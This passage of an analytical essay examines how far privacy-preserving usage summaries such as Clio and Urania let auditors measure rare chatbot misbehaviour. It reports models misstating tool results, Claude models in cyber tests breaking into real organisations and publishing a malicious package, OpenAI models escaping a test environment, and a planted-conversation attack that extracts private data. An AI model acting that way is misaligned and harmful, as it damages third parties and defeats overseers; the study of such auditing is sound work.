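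Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured the first step in this process, whether people stop after a refusal. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, the same model can refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical request from another. Kireyev compared such cases in WildChat and LMSYS and recorded whether the user wrote again after the model's first reply. In seven of the 13 pairs of model and dataset that allowed a precise estimate, users were clearly less likely to write again after a refusal, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six pairs showed no clear effect. The estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo was positive, though too uncertain to rule out zero, and Kireyev attributes it to users who repeated the refused request.

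These results depend on there being no other relevant difference between the refused users and the others, such as a writing style that affects both the model's reply and the user's patience. They also cover only what happens within a conversation. The bias in a monthly statistic depends mostly on whether people return the next week, switch to another company's model or learn not to ask.

### What the interface encourages

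Chatbot Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers and asks them to pick the better one, which encourages people to test the models. WildChat's conversations come from an ordinary free chat service. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes the LMSYS conversations as shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and the WildChat conversations as closer to real needs, with more complex instructions.

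An interface that makes it easy to reply probably raises the rate of abandoned answers. A form that returns one answer and closes would lower that rate toward zero, as would an API program that sends a single request. A chat window without tools would lower the rate of unauthorized actions.

The effect of an interface is hard to separate from the effect of the people it attracts. Suh and Chang compared three datasets, and their classifier identified a conversation's source 68.8% of the time from the first user message alone, compared with 72.5% from all the user's messages. Much of the difference between the datasets therefore existed before users had seen a reply. But users had already seen the page and knew what the site was for, so the result doesn't show whether the page changed their requests or attracted people who would have made those requests anyway. A company could find out by randomly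 assigning its own users to two versions of a product.

### Reweighting and the trait nobody recorded

An auditor who knows how the sample differs from the traffic of interest can correct for the difference by reweighting, as in the earlier estimate based on short and long exchanges. This means weighting each group's rate by the group's share of the traffic of interest rather than its share of the sample.

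Suppose that 80% of the sampled conversations come from paid accounts and 20% from free ones, while the true split across all consumer traffic is 40% and 60%. Claude abandons a correct answer in 1% of the sampled paid conversations and 3% of the free ones. The raw rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3%, or 1.4%. Reweighting to match the true split gives 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 3%, or 2.2%. The reweighted rate is correct if, within each plan, the sampled conversations resemble the rest.

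Now suppose the plan itself has no effect. Claude gives in to 10% of users who insist and to nobody else, and users who insist are less likely to share their data. The developer recorded the plan but not whether the user insisted.

| Plan | Share of sample | Share of all consumer traffic | Users who insist, in sample | Users who insist, in all consumer traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 80% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
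| Free | 20% | 60% | 30% | 50% |

The rates in the sample are still 1% and 3%, so reweighting gives 2.2%. But across all consumer traffic, Claude gives in to 2% of paid users and 5% of free users, so the true rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 5%, or 3.8%. Nothing in the sample would reveal the error. Reweighting can also make an estimate worse. If only 10% of paid users and 5% of free users insisted across all consumer traffic, the true rate would be 0.7%, and the raw 1.4% would be closer to it than the reweighted 2.2%.

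To reweight by insistence, the developer would have needed to record it and to know that 38% of all users insist, but that information is in the conversations it doesn't have. Companies can easily reweight by traits they record for everyone, such as plan, country and language, but the traits most likely to affect a model's behavior are often in the conversation text.

A recorded trait may explain little about how people use a model. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that heavy users triggered classifiers for emotional conversation more often than a comparison group did, in some cases more than twice as often, so reweighting by amount of use would help. But among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely triggered the classifiers, while a few did so in over half of their conversations. A sample with the right share of heavy users could still give a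 badly wrong rate if it had too few of that small group. Another recorded trait, whether users had given ChatGPT standing instructions, made no meaningful difference.

Suh and Chang tested a more ambitious correction. They labeled conversations from three datasets by purpose, by topic and by how later messages related to earlier ones. For each pair of datasets, they then selected subsets that matched on these labels and on conversation length. A new classifier could still tell the subsets apart 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That was only 3 to 6 points lower than before matching. When they instead matched conversations on classifier scores, most of the differences in purpose and topic also shrank. Reweighting by these scores might therefore work better for an auditor than reweighting by categories, but computing them requires text from both populations.

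A model might still misbehave at the same rate on the matched subsets, because a classifier may pick up differences in phrasing that don't affect the model's behavior.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The study by Williams and colleagues deals more directly with misbehavior and supports the best reply to the worries above. If conversations with one model can predict how often its successor will misbehave, differences between samples may matter less than they appear to.

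The researchers picked random user messages from ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They cut off each conversation after that message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content and false claims about the use of tools. The researchers used the share of replies it flagged as their forecast. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its real replies so the researchers could compare the two rates.

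To make forecasts for GPT-5.4, the researchers replayed conversations with GPT-5.2. They registered forecasts before the release, then improved their software and replaced the forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They checked the new forecasts against about 700,000 conversations from March 2026. They also tested the method on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

In one of the most accurate forecasts, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results in 198 of every 100,000 replies. The measured figure was 207, up from 65 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Across all three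 releases, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That figure partly reflects the easier task of telling common misbehavior from rare, since the rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored slightly worse on average than the simplest forecast, that nothing would change, though it scored better in 11 of 20 categories. Many rates barely changed between the two models, which favored that forecast. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer in eight.

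The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

They then asked how much of the error came from the conversations and how much from the simulator. Let F be the forecast rate, P the rate after release, and S the rate when GPT-5.4 replies in the simulator to conversations from its own release. Then

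F/P = (F/S) × (S/P).

F/S isolates the effect of using older conversations, because F and S use the same model and simulator. S/P isolates the effect of the simulator. If older conversations raised the rate by half and the simulator halved it, the forecast would be 75% of the true rate, so the two errors would partly cancel. In the results, the simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause of the simulator's errors was a difference between their replay software and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed that difference.

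The older conversations still gave usable forecasts for GPT-5.4, even though they came from people who had been adapting to GPT-5.2's refusals. The missing requests seem to have distorted these rates only modestly over a few months and between similar models.

The researchers also describe when the method could fail. New applications, world events, seasons and changes in privacy settings can alter the conversations. Misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to its standing instructions complicate that comparison. The researchers warn that the method may not work if a model's abilities suddenly expand. It also depends on accurate graders and can miss very rare failures.

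### From one slice of traffic to another

OpenAI made and checked the forecasts on the same kind of traffic, from consumers who allowed the use of their data. A bias that affects the forecast and the observed rate equally can't show up as a forecast error. If the true rate among people who opted out were ten times higher, the forecast for those who stayed in would be just as accurate. The main results therefore show that the method carries over from one period and model to the next, but not whether it carries over to a different group of users.

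A second experiment used conversations from different users. For each of the three newer models, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the results with ChatGPT traffic after release. The WildChat users had come to a different website, under different consent terms, and mostly years earlier. Given those differences, the average error increased surprisingly little, from a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. Most categories were within a factor of three on average.

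WildChat is enough for an auditor who wants to know roughly which failures are common, but it is much weaker support for a claim that one model is safer than another. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better in a category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error on categories such as deception rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

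These figures give an auditor some basis for assuming that rates on two general chat services differ by less than a factor of ten. They don't support the same assumption for agents or business software. Both WildChat and the ChatGPT sample consist of conversations with OpenAI models, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat would predict rates for other companies' models as well.

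To simulate agents, the researchers needed different data. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, and they had another model imitate the tools. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the matching code, records of past tool responses and read-only network access, that figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. So replay can be realistic for agents, but only with detailed records of agents at work. The experiment didn't test whether ordinary chats could predict the agents' behavior.

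## Rare and severe events below the sample and the cluster threshold

The misbehavior that Williams and colleagues tried to forecast occurred between one and several hundred times per 100,000 replies. Some failures would matter at much lower rates. Suppose that once in every million conversations, a tenant asks Claude how to restart a broken boiler and gets instructions that would fill the apartment with carbon monoxide. At ten million conversations a day (an invented figure), ten tenants a day would get those instructions.

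An auditor who has only the published clusters can learn of the problem only if the sample includes some of these conversations, the software groups them into their own cluster, and that cluster passes the aggregation threshold.

### Getting into the sample

A random sample of one million conversations contains one of the boiler cases on average, but the probability that it contains none is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 63%. With 250,000 conversations, the approximate size of each sample in Anthropic's 2026 pilot, that chance falls to 22%.

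A sample is even less likely to include an event that happens only once. If the event occurs in one of 80 million conversations held over eight days, a sample of one million of those conversations has a 1 in 80 chance of including it.

A developer can improve these odds by sampling more conversations. A sample of three million would have a 95% chance of including at least one boiler case, and processing it would cost about $1,500 at the 2024 prices that Tamkin and colleagues used. Clustering and the threshold are harder to overcome.

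### Forming a cluster

Suppose the larger sample contains three boiler cases. If the facet is what the user wanted, their summaries will look like those of every other request for help with a boiler, and k-means will group them with those requests. A facet for whether the answer was dangerous would give the three cases distinctive summaries, but three are still too few to form a cluster.

K-means can leave rare summaries without their own cluster because it has a fixed number of centers to place. Suppose 400 summaries about household repairs form one cluster, and one odd summary lies at a distance of 1 from their center. Giving the odd summary its own center would reduce the total squared distance by about 1. If splitting a large group of coding requests in two would reduce the total by 40, the center is better used there. With m odd summaries at the same point, giving them a center would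 reduce the total by 400m/(400 + m), so it takes 45 of them to beat the split. Any fewer would stay in the household repairs cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their clustering can produce poor groupings for "rare, outlier topics".

A cluster's label is also unlikely to reveal a few dangerous answers. The labeling model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries it reads, rather than only one or two, so a label that omits three dangerous answers is correct by that standard. Anthropic warns that labels tend to emphasize the most concerning conversations in a cluster. A rare case may therefore sometimes affect the wording, but readers couldn't tell from the label whether it described three conversations or 400.

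### Passing the threshold

Suppose the software groups every dangerous answer correctly, and Anthropic publishes only clusters of at least 50 conversations, a minimum chosen here for illustration. A sample of one million would contain 50 cases on average only if the rate were 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times the rate of the boiler cases. Even at that rate, the sample would have fewer than 50 cases almost half the time. For a 95% chance of reaching the minimum, the rate would have to be about 1 in 16,000.

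Anthropic notes that differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters. If 120 dangerous answers are split into three clusters of 40, none passes the threshold, although a single cluster of 120 would. Merging small clusters keeps their conversations in the published data but can hide what they contain. If the software combines 40 dangerous answers about boilers with 30 harmless ones about water pressure, the resulting cluster of 70 passes, perhaps under the label "Help with household heating and plumbing".

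The minimum number of accounts is harder to overcome than the minimum number of conversations. If a cluster needs 50 accounts and only 30 people ever use Claude for a particular kind of attack, that use will stay hidden even if the sample includes every conversation. Severe misuse may well come from a few determined people.

Tallies of multiple-choice answers can sometimes reveal counts below the threshold. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, with a published table showing that users' frustration was low in 70% and medium in 29%. The table omits the "high" category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy harm in itself. An auditor could detect a single severe case in the same way, provided someone had defined its category in advance and the table omitted no other category.

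### What zero cases can rule out

If an auditor finds no cases of an event in n conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

If a labeler finds no cases in 250,000 conversations, the upper limit on the event's rate is about 1 in 83,000. At ten million conversations a day, there could be up to 120 events a day, even if the labeler never misses a case. A labeler with recall r effectively examines only rn of n conversations, so the limit rises to 3/(rn).

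Recall can be low for harmful content. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These figures only roughly approximate recall, since some of the conversations may not have broken any rule, but they give a sense of how much low recall can move the limit.

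| What the auditor finds | Highest rate still plausible | Events a day at ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No cases among 2.28 million conversations, perfect recall | 1 in 760,000 | 13 |
| No cases among 250,000, perfect recall | 1 in 83,000 | 120 |
| No cases among 250,000, 60% recall | 1 in 50,000 | 200 |
| No cases among 250,000, 31% recall | 1 in 26,000 | 390 |
| No published cluster from 250,000, minimum of 50 | 1 in 4,000 | 2,500 |

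The first row uses the largest sample that Tamkin and colleagues list, which they collected to compare languages. The last row shows how much less an auditor learns from a missing cluster than from a count of zero. With a minimum cluster size of 50, the published list would look the same whether the sample contained 49 cases or none. Samples would have to contain about 62 cases on average before the chance of getting 49 or fewer fell to 5%. This calculation assumes that every case lands in one correctly labeled cluster.

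Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that Claude never gives the dangerous boiler advice or gives it once in a million conversations. A perfect labeler then reads 250,000 conversations and finds no cases. If Claude does give the advice at that rate, the labeler had a 78% chance of finding none, so the auditor should lower the probability of that hypothesis only from 50% to about 44%. If the auditor sees only a list of clusters with a minimum size of 50, the probability should stay at 50%, because the list would be the same under both hypotheses.

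Finding no cases of a behavior in a large sample is strong evidence that the behavior isn't common. If Claude abandoned correct answers in 1% of conversations, a labeler that caught only one case in twenty would still flag about 125 cases among 250,000 conversations. A count of zero would practically rule out that rate. Like every result in the table, however, it would apply only to the sampled traffic and period, so it wouldn't cover an attack that began the following month.

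Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio can't conclusively prove absence, and they warn that users who deliberately disguise harmful behavior may escape detection. They also call Clio "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### What formal privacy hides

Clio's thresholds make a single conversation hard to find but set no exact limit on what a reader could infer. Differential privacy does. Let M be the whole process that turns conversations into a publication. Let x be a dataset that includes one of the boiler conversations, and x′ the same dataset without it. M adds random noise, so either dataset could produce many different publications. By the definition in *Urania*, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets that differ by one record and every set E of possible publications,

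Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the protection fails.

Suppose an auditor tests the publication to determine whether the boiler conversation was in the data. Let E be the set of publications for which the test is positive. The left side of the inequality is the test's true positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false positive rate. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a test with a 1% false positive rate can detect the conversation at most 2.7% of the time. No test can exceed that limit, however much computing power it uses, because the inequality holds for every set E.

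Anyone trying to learn whether Marta had asked about her lease would face the same limit. With only the published statistics, finding her conversation is the same statistical problem as finding the boiler conversation, so a method that stops a snoop from finding hers also stops an auditor from finding the one about the boiler.

The limit weakens quickly as the number of records grows. With δ = 0, applying the inequality once for each of m conversations replaces e^ε with e^(mε). At ε = 1 and a 1% false positive rate, a test for three conversations could detect them up to 20% of the time. For five, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. Differential privacy can therefore hide a catastrophe that appears in a single conversation while still letting published statistics reveal a common pattern.

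*Urania*, from Google Research, applies this guarantee to a system like Clio. It finds cluster centers with a noisy version of k-means and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a minimum. For each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a prepared list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. In a separate call, a language model writes the cluster's summary from those keywords alone.

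Rare events can disappear at several of these steps. In the versions that build the keyword list privately, a keyword generally needs support from many conversations to get onto the list, which has about 200 entries. If "carbon monoxide" isn't among them, no summary can use it. Noise can also push an empty cluster past the minimum, in which case the system gives it random keywords and publishes a summary of conversations that never took place.

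The guarantee covers only the published output. A developer that holds the transcripts can still search them, so the limit applies to auditors who work from that output.

### Leaks and the pressure for higher thresholds

Two recent attempts to break informal protections suggest that it would be risky for a developer to rely on them to keep its thresholds low and publish more detail.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio. The attacker plants specially written conversations in the data so that a published summary reveals something about another user. The researchers mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat and tried to learn each invented patient's disease. The attacker knew only the patient's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attack identified the disease for 39%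 of patients, compared with 22% for a guess made without Clio's output.

The attack worked less often on larger samples. With 100,000 conversations and the copy running on Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms extracted the disease for 2% of patients, but every answer the attack gave was correct. In a separate test, the researchers ran Clio's privacy check on 163 clusters that had revealed a disease, and it would have removed none of them.

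Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical. It publishes the sampling window only after a study ends, and an attacker's conversations would have to be randomly sampled, cluster together and pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand, and that malicious users already operate on a large scale.

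Anthropic has the better argument about an attack on one particular person. If a study draws 250,000 conversations from 300 million, the victim's conversation has a 1 in 1,200 chance of being in the sample. But that protection comes from sampling, not from the layers meant to keep private details out of summaries, which Annamalai and colleagues showed can fail together.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a simpler weakness, summaries that quote users directly. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted recognizable strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of them. When the software summarized each cluster by quoting examples, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then set a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and removed text that looked like personal data. The leaks stopped, but published clusters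 fell from 54 to 32.

We can learn little about Clio from the leak rate, because Clio paraphrases conversations and tells its models to leave out names. Mehta also tested the minimum cluster size and the text filter only together, and the filter included patterns written to match the planted strings, so it is unclear how much the minimum contributed. The loss of clusters is more informative for an audit. The published clusters still contained 93% of the planted strings, so the minimum probably removed only about 7% of conversations, but it removed 41% of the clusters. A minimum size can therefore remove many topics, starting with the smallest, while removing little traffic.

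Developers are still likely to move toward higher minimums. After privacy testers linked one of the pilot's clusters to an open-source project, Anthropic said it would raise its minimums "substantially" in future studies. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users.

If the minimum rose from 50 conversations to 500, a behavior would have to occur in 1 in 500 conversations, rather than 1 in 5,000, to become visible in a sample of 250,000. Sampling 2.5 million conversations would cancel that effect, at a cost of about $1,200 at 2024 prices. A larger sample can't compensate for a higher minimum number of accounts when only a few people are responsible for the behavior. Planted conversations count toward the minimum too, so raising it wouldn't fully stop them, but an attacker would need more conversations and more accounts.

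In tests by Annamalai and colleagues, the attack was much less reliable against *Urania*, which has a formal privacy guarantee, than against Clio. With Claude models and ε = 25, only 48% of the diseases the attack named were correct for *Urania*, compared with 100% for Clio. The formal guarantee is weak at such a large ε, so the improvement came mostly from the noise. The researchers also note that the noise reduces the number of topics the summaries cover, and that formal privacy often does the most damage to results about outliers, which an auditor of rare events needs.

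### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provides a real case for checking these limits. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. In some runs, Claude attacked real organizations.

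Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them, or about 1 run in 23,500. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used login details stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a third organization's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

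The test runs took place outside the customer traffic that Anthropic samples for its published studies. If Anthropic had put all 141,006 through a research run, sorting by request would have grouped the six with thousands of other capture-the-flag exercises, because they had the same kind of instructions. A facet about Claude's conduct might also have missed them, since Claude's written reasoning often treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and a summary could easily have repeated that. Even with perfect summaries, six runs would have been far too few for a cluster minimum of 50, and runs by one company and its partner would probably not have met any minimum for separate accounts.

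Reading a random sample of the transcripts would also have been unreliable, because a sample of 10,000 runs had a 36% chance of including at least one of the six.

Anthropic found the incidents by looking for them specifically. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own tests two days later for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It identified all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two affected organizations it had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

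The search was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Accounts differ on why the July review missed it. SecurityWeek reports that the review overlooked a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR's independent investigation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the AI system that searched the transcripts initially missed the case. Searching more transcripts would fix a gap in coverage, but it would not necessarily help if the system misses cases in the transcripts it searches.

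Anthropic later extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. SecurityWeek reports more narrowly that it found no other cases "of comparable or greater severity". If the search covered every relevant transcript, no sampling error remains, and the main uncertainty is how many cases it missed. If it detected three in four incidents, for example, four known incidents would suggest that it missed one or two.

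### Searching for rare cases directly

A developer can detect much rarer events than its published clusters suggest. Anthropic's safety runs have no aggregation threshold, so authorized staff would see a cluster of three conversations if one formed. They can also make small clusters more likely to form by first narrowing the traffic they analyze.

Tamkin and colleagues report that when Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop in October 2024, Claude picked out conversations in which it had used a computer, and Clio clustered only those. Staff used the results to refine their safety measures and act against accounts that broke the rules. Before the 2024 US elections, the screening question covered conversations related to the topic "even if only loosely". Such a broad question keeps more harmless conversations but misses fewer relevant ones. When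 a cluster looked suspicious, staff often ran Clio again for a closer look.

Suppose 40 conversations in a million contain dangerous boiler advice. A screening question about heating and gas appliances keeps 2,000 conversations, including all 40, which raises the dangerous share from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 50. If the analyst asks for 50 clusters, they will average 40 conversations each. The dangerous conversations could then form their own cluster, provided the facet covers the safety of the advice.

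Screening can also help research runs. If the developer screened ten million conversations instead of one million, the expected number of dangerous cases would be 400. Those cases could then meet a minimum of 50 conversations, provided they came from enough accounts. Anthropic recommends a similar step for studying problems in Claude's behavior, using a separate classifier to select conversations before clustering.

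A classifier can also check every conversation individually, which removes the need for sampling and clustering. It can catch an event that happens once in a hundred million conversations if it recognizes that event. With events this rare, even a small false positive rate will produce far more false alarms than real cases, so someone has to confirm what the classifier flags.

These methods answer much of the objection, but all of them require someone to decide in advance what to look for. Clio's open-ended clusters can reveal behavior nobody anticipated if it is common enough, and classifiers can find very rare behavior if somebody has described it. Neither is well suited to a rare failure nobody has thought of. The July incidents were failures of this kind until OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look.

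Once a developer has found rare cases, it can publish their number without publishing a cluster. Suppose reviewers confirm 40 dangerous boiler answers among 300 million conversations. The developer could add to this count the kind of random noise that *Urania* uses for cluster sizes. At ε = 1, the noise changes a count by more than three only about 3% of the time, however many conversations the developer has searched. The published figure might be 38 or 41, and outsiders would learn that the classifier had found the behavior in roughly 1 in 7.5 million conversations. To estimate the true rate, they would also need the classifier's recall, which the developer could measure on known cases.

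The noise would still hide the difference between zero cases and one. It would also protect only single conversations, a limitation that Annamalai and colleagues note in *Urania*. If all 40 cases might have come from one person, the developer would need about 40 times as much noise to protect that person, and outsiders could learn almost nothing from the count.

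## Errors in machine-written labels and the rates built on them

When reviewers confirm every flagged case, the developer can publish a count without false alarms. Most published rates have no such check. A model reads each conversation and labels whether the behavior occurred, and the developer divides the number of flags by the number of conversations. If the behavior is rare, the rate can depend almost entirely on the labeling model's mistakes.

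### When most flags are false

Suppose Claude abandons a correct answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A labeler catches 90% of these cases (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations (its false positive rate). In a sample of one million conversations, 100 contain the behavior, and the labeler flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. The developer would report 10,089 cases, or about 1% of conversations, roughly 100 times the true rate.

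In general, let p be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. True cases add r·p to the measured rate and innocent conversations add f·(1 − p), so the measured rate m is

m = r·p + f·(1 − p).

As p approaches zero, m approaches f. The table shows what the same labeler would report for behaviors of different prevalence.

| True prevalence | Measured rate | Share of flags that are real |
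|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1.00% | None |

This labeler would be good enough for a behavior that occurs in a fifth of conversations, but for a rare behavior, even a large change would barely affect the measured rate. If a new version of Claude gave in ten times as often, at 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the measured rate would rise only from 1.01% to 1.09%. The labeler's overall accuracy of about 99% doesn't reveal this problem, since a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

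*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses a language model to label a sample of posts every day and estimate what share of views went to content that broke its rules. By the paper's calculation, a false positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of all detections false when prevalence is also 0.1%. With 90% recall, the measured rate would be about 90% too high, whereas missed cases alone would make it only 10% too low. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to minimize false positives while keeping recall above a set level. It also treats a sudden rise as suspect until it has relabeled the same posts and experts have checked the ones that influenced the result most.

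By contrast, Anthropic acknowledges that Clio's prompts for describing clusters favor recall over precision, the share of flags that are correct. This suits investigators, who will look more closely at whatever the tool finds, but nobody does so in a research run, and the false alarms stay in the results.

### Correcting a measured rate

A developer that knows r and f can solve the equation for the true prevalence:

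p = (m − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, m is 1.0089%, f is 1% and r is 90%, so the correction gives (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate.

If the developer assumes a false positive rate of 0.9% instead of the true 1%, the corrected prevalence is about 12 in 10,000, twelve times too high. If it assumes 1.1%, the result is about −10 in 10,000, which is impossible. An error in the recall has a much smaller effect. Assuming 80% instead of 90% changes the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.1 in 10,000.

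The false positive rate therefore has to be known very precisely. To estimate this prevalence to within half its value, reviewers would have to check the labeler on about 19 million innocent conversations, many more than the sample contains. For a behavior with a prevalence of 20%, a few hundred checks would be enough.

Dobi and colleagues correct their published figures only when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeler's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. In the example, the false positive rate is 99% of the measured rate. They draw the posts for human checking from the same random sample as the measurement, because error rates from a test set collected for convenience may not apply to real traffic.

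### What Clio's accuracy figures cover

The best-known accuracy figure for Clio, 94%, comes from a test on artificial data. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 chats in several languages from a known list of topics, then checked whether Clio sorted them into the right broad categories. Guessing would have been 5% accurate. They also checked real output by hand, and according to Anthropic's 2026 guidance for users of its data, roughly 3% of conversations were not clearly described by their cluster.

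These are good results for a chart of common uses, but readers can infer little from them about small categories. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations belong to a rare category and Clio sorts 94% of all conversations correctly. If one in a hundred of the misplaced conversations lands in the rare category, it will contain about 154 conversations, 60 of which don't belong there.

Both figures measure only how well Clio identifies topics, which is a more serious limit for an audit. Anthropic warns that the 2024 paper did not validate facets that ask Claude to judge a model's behavior or a user's emotional state, and that nobody should cite the published accuracy figures to support such clusters. These judgments are also harder than identifying a topic. A model can identify the topic of Marta's conversation just by recognizing a letter to a landlord, but to notice that Claude abandoned a correct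 answer, it has to understand the lease and recognize that the cousin's opinion was no reason to read it differently.

The wording of a question can also cause errors. If a facet asks what Claude did wrong and offers no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find some fault, however small, in every conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a question about users' attitudes to running. Claude might decide that somebody who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic removed one facet from Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading clusters.

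If a question forces Claude to name a fault, r and f in the equation both equal 100%. The measured rate is then 100% whatever the true prevalence, and the Rogan–Gladen correction fails because its denominator, r − f, is zero. Anthropic recommends adding an option such as "nothing notable" or screening the conversations first.

Cluster labels can also make ordinary behavior sound worse than it was. The prompt that produces them includes the instruction that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", and Claude tends to name an issue when asked about harms. Anthropic's examples include legal guidance labeled "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging labeled "overconfidence". Claude's first answer to Marta, the correct one, could have received either label. A cluster called "Assistant gave uncredentialed legal advice" might therefore contain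 mostly accurate explanations of leases.

Cluster sizes are also uncertain. Two runs over the same conversations produce different clusters, so a small difference in size may be due to chance. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, though Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If 3% of conversations include a legal question and a third of those are mainly about something else, the legal clusters might contain only 2% of conversations.

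Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with fixed categories, which avoid most of these problems. The labeler can still assign a conversation to the wrong category, so the developer has to measure the labeler's error rates.

### A rate of fewer than 1 in 1,000

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) followed the recommended approach in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often Claude could leave people with false beliefs, or make value judgments and personal decisions for them. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript usually doesn't show what the user went on to believe or do.

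Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales, three for disempowerment potential and four for circumstances that might make it worse, such as the user's vulnerability. On the scale for distorted beliefs, "severe" covered cases in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. Of the three forms of disempowerment potential, this one was most often rated severe, in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140.

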